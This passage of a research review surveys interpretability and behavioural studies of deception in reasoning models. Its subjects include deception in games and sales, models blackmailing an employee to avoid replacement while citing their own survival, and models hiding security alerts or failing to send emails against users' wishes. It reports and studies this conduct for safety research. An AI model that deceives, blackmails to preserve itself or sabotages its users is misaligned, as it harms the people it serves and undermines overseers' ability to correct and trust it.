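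Even a detector that transfers between settings may not show what to change in the model. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) compared probing and steering across the two settings in its title and found that being able to detect deception did not necessarily mean being able to control it.

### Resampling a text from successive points

When a model reasons before it answers, researchers can find out how much each sentence matters by resampling. They keep the first k sentences, let the model finish the text many times, and count the outcomes:

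estimated probability of deception after sentence k = deceptive continuations / all continuations

If 17 of 50 continuations are deceptive after the sixth sentence and 40 of 50 after the seventh, the estimated probability of deception rises from 0.34 to 0.80. The seventh sentence made deception much more likely, even if it contains nothing false.

Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, did this on a large scale. They built on work by Bogdan and colleagues (2025), who used resampling to look for "thought anchors", sentences with an unusually large influence on the reasoning that follows. Merrill and Srivastava placed four reasoning models in five situations that reward deception, without ever telling them to deceive. In each one, a fixed rule determines what counts as deceptive:

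| Situation | Counted as deceptive |
|---|---|
| Card game | Announcing a rank that doesn't match the cards played |
| Guiding someone through a maze, paid per instruction | Recommending a move that isn't on a shortest path |
| Giving investment advice on commission | Recommending the product that pays the adviser most and suits the client least |
| Selling a used car | Hiding or playing down a known defect |
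| Negotiating a job offer | Claiming a better rival offer than exists |

They define a commitment juncture as a sentence that raises the probability of deception by more than 0.3. With 50 continuations per point, the standard error of each estimate is at most 0.07 and that of a difference at most 0.10, so the threshold is about three standard errors. The results varied widely between models:

| Model | Deceptive texts with a juncture | Average position in the reasoning |
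|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 16.0% | 57.3% |

In three of the four models, most deceptive texts had no juncture. The probability may have risen in smaller steps or been high from the start. In these texts, there may be no single sentence that contains the decision.

The average positions also depend on how Merrill and Srivastava chose the texts. They kept a situation only if the model produced both an honest and a deceptive text from it. This excludes situations in which the model always deceives, where the prompt alone may determine the outcome. The figures therefore don't show that models usually commit to deception about 60% of the way through their reasoning. Merrill and Srivastava also acknowledge that the maze rule labels honest mistakes as deception.

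Human readers checked some of the junctures. Their majority verdict was "deceptive" in 26.1% of cases when the text stopped just before the juncture, and in 78.7% when it included the next sentence. Readers can therefore usually see the plan change in the detected sentences.

### Patching a commitment

Merrill and Srivastava then looked for attention heads that influence the model's choice at these junctures. They compared the sentence that committed the model to deception with an alternative that followed the same opening but led to honesty. As the model processed the deceptive sentence, they replaced head outputs with those from the honest one and measured how much less probable the deceptive sentence became. On the card game, they chose the smallest group of top-ranked heads whose replacement at least halved this probability. The group contained between 0.8% and 8.3% of the heads, depending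 on the model.

Patching these heads reduced the probability by 45.5% to 75.4% on new card games and by 30.7% to 77.3% in the other four situations. Patching random heads usually reduced it by less than 15%, but by about 27% in GPT-OSS-20B. Inserting outputs from unrelated deceptive sentences also reduced it less than inserting the honest ones.

The transfer between situations is impressive, but the test measures the probability of particular words. The inserted outputs come from a sentence with different words, so they could make the original sentence less likely without making the model more honest. A control could insert outputs from a second deceptive sentence that follows the same opening but expresses the plan differently. If this made the original sentence less likely by the same amount, the heads would be carrying information about the wording.

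Steering is a more direct test because it measures what the model does. Merrill and Srivastava used ten openings per situation with R1-Distill Qwen-7B and pushed the selected heads towards honesty for the first 50 tokens after each one. The rate of deception fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They expected a modest effect because the model can return to deception once the steering stops. They tested only this model, and the result doesn't show whether the steering changed a decision or just made certain phrases less likely.

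### When a removed sentence comes back

A model can restore a deleted idea a few sentences later, much as its later layers can make up for a missing component. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) measured this in a scenario where a model can blackmail an employee to avoid being replaced. They took 20 texts ending in blackmail from each of four models and resampled 100 times from each sentence. When an idea came back, they resampled again until it no longer returned, and they called the number of attempts its resilience. They then compared the outcomes with and without the idea.

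Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", usually took one to four attempts to remove, and removing them hardly affected the outcome. Sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. Macar and colleagues infer that the remarks about survival are mostly rationalisations.

That seems right about the remarks, but it doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive. The threat of replacement stays in the prompt, and the model can attend to it at every token without mentioning it. We would have to remove the threat to test whether self-preservation is a motive.

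They also showed that hidden influences can build up gradually. They gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected texts that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening sentences of each text into a prompt without the hint and let the model finish. The more sentences they moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a jump at any one sentence. The hint had biased many small steps, such as whether the model stopped to reconsider.

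### When an agent settles on an action

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked a choice in a simpler setting, a small grid where GPT-OSS-20B had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. At many points in the model's reasoning, the researchers made it choose a direction immediately and recorded the probability of each direction. They define commitment as the point after which the most probable direction no longer changes.

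The median commitment came 49% of the way through the reasoning, after an average of six changes of preference. When the model also stated its choice explicitly, its preference had almost always settled before the statement, by a median of 523 tokens. These results are compatible with Merrill and Srivastava's later positions because the methods measure different things. Forcing an answer shows what the model would choose at that point, while resampling shows what it will probably choose after more reasoning. Every text also has a commitment as Okcu and colleagues define it, since there is always a last change, but a text may have no juncture.

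They also asked the model questions about its surroundings at each point. Its preferred direction changed 682 times, but an answer about its current situation also became correct or incorrect in only 14 of those cases. In three cases it correctly answered that a wall blocked its path and still chose to walk into it. The choice therefore often changed without a visible correction in the model's answers, although separate questions may not capture everything it represents.

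Changing the text easily redirected the model's choice. When Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model switched to that choice every time its eventual choice had a probability below 0.7, and 62.5% of the time when the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed its preference 9.6% of the time. Macar and colleagues, by contrast, found that handwritten sentences did little to discourage blackmail, while sentences sampled from the model itself sometimes prevented it completely. The results may differ because Okcu and colleagues demanded an answer immediately, whereas Macar and colleagues let the model continue, so it could ignore or correct a sentence that didn't fit.

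Editing the activations had much less effect. Okcu and colleagues steered the last 12 or so reasoning tokens towards a chosen direction. This produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing the activations of the whole window worked in 20.8% of cases at the best layer. The model could still attend to the earlier reasoning, which may be why local edits had little effect.

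### What makes a model act against its users' wishes

The clearest evidence about goals comes from experiments on behaviour. In *Propensity Inference*, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models in 11 environments where a model could do something its users wouldn't approve of. In one, a spam filter could hide a security alert about an AI. In another, an assistant could fail to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The researchers varied 12 factors independently and collected 628,653 samples.

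Six factors were strategic, meaning that they should matter to an agent pursuing a goal. They included whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with what people wanted and whether the action would work. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text, along with instructions about how to behave. The researchers fitted this model:

log-odds of an unsanctioned action = b + c₁(F₁) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂)

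Each c is the effect of one factor. To compare the two groups, let S be the improvement in fit from the strategic factors alone, N the improvement from the other six alone, and T the improvement from all 12. Then:

strategic share = [S + (T − N)] / 2T

The share averages what the strategic factors contribute on their own and what they add to the others. If S is 50, N is 40 and T is 100, the share is (50 + (100 − 40))/(2 × 100) = 55%. Most of the 17 models with conclusive data had shares between 30% and 70%, and the average was slightly over half. The data for the other six models were inconclusive. The share didn't clearly rise or fall as models became more capable.

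Goal instructions and goal conflicts had the most consistent effects, and 92% of their clear effects were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. Threats to the model had less consistent effects, and whether the action would work made little difference. The researchers take this as some evidence that models respond more to the salient parts of a story than to the consequences of their actions, though they note that their cues about whether an action would work were often subtle.

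The formula contains no interaction terms, so it assumes that the effects add in log-odds. That could hide the very pattern we would expect from a strategic agent, which should act when it has something to gain and the action will work. Here are invented log-odds for such an agent:

| | Action would fail | Action would work |
|---|---|---|
| No goal conflict | −4 | −4 |
| Goal conflict | −4 | −1 |

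The interaction contrast is −1 − (−4) − (−4) + (−4) = 3. With equal numbers of samples in each cell, a logistic regression without interactions would give two separate effects of about 2.3 each. Järviniemi and colleagues varied the factors independently and have released their data, so other researchers could test for this interaction.

### Why effects on behaviour don't locate a process

Even a large and consistent effect wouldn't show which process the factor changed. A goal conflict might change what the model prefers, how it understands the request, or whether it thinks it is in a test. Any of these changes could double the odds of an unsanctioned action.

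In the email environment, recent Claude models almost always sent the email when there was no goal conflict but often failed to send it when there was one. This could be mistaken for sabotage, but the transcripts show that the models often asked the user for clarification first. The conflict may have made the request seem more doubtful without giving the models a motive to obstruct it. Goal conflicts also made the Claude 4.5 models more likely to say that they might be in a test, so the conflicts didn't affect only preferences. Järviniemi and colleagues call their method behaviourist and say that it didn't produce an explicit model of how the systems decide.

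A researcher could combine these factors with the transplants that Macar and colleagues used, independently varying whether the prompt contains a goal conflict and whether the model wrote its reasoning under one. If reasoning written under a conflict reproduced the whole effect when transplanted into a prompt without one, the conflict would act through the written text. If the effect still depended on the prompt when the reasoning stayed the same, the conflict would also act through a route other than the text. Each route might contain several processes.

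### Intervening on a goal

Few studies intervene on goals inside a model. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to decode an agent's plans. It found that activations before reasoning encoded longer plans, while those after reasoning mainly encoded the next action.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) also changed activations in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, using Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B, a 64-layer model that writes computer code. Each prompt listed two to four tasks, such as checking whether any word in a list is a palindrome. They found 122 attention heads, in layers 28 to 55, whose output represents the next task. When they inserted this output while the model was processing a program in another programming language, the model often began the same task there, with different code. The output therefore seems to represent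 the task separately from the code used to carry it out.

The researchers then tested how the model keeps track of its task. A transformer can't pass a result from one token to the next indefinitely, because each transfer uses up at least one layer. They propose that the model instead keeps rereading the task list and comparing it with the code so far. To check this, they changed what a wider group of 250 attention heads read from the task list, without changing the prompt itself. The model switched to the substituted task about 94% of the time. In another test, they replaced the heads' queries, which determine what the heads look for, with queries from a run that had completed more tasks. The model then skipped the task it should have done next about 57% of the time, compared with 3% when they used random heads.

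If models pursue other goals this way, they keep remaking the choice of what to do next. That could also help explain why Okcu and colleagues' local edits failed, since the model could have recovered its choice from the surrounding text. But the coding prompts stated every task and gave the model no reason to prefer one over another. To study a safety-relevant choice, researchers could write a prompt in which the user's request conflicts with another goal, change which of the two these heads read, and see whether the model's action changes to match.
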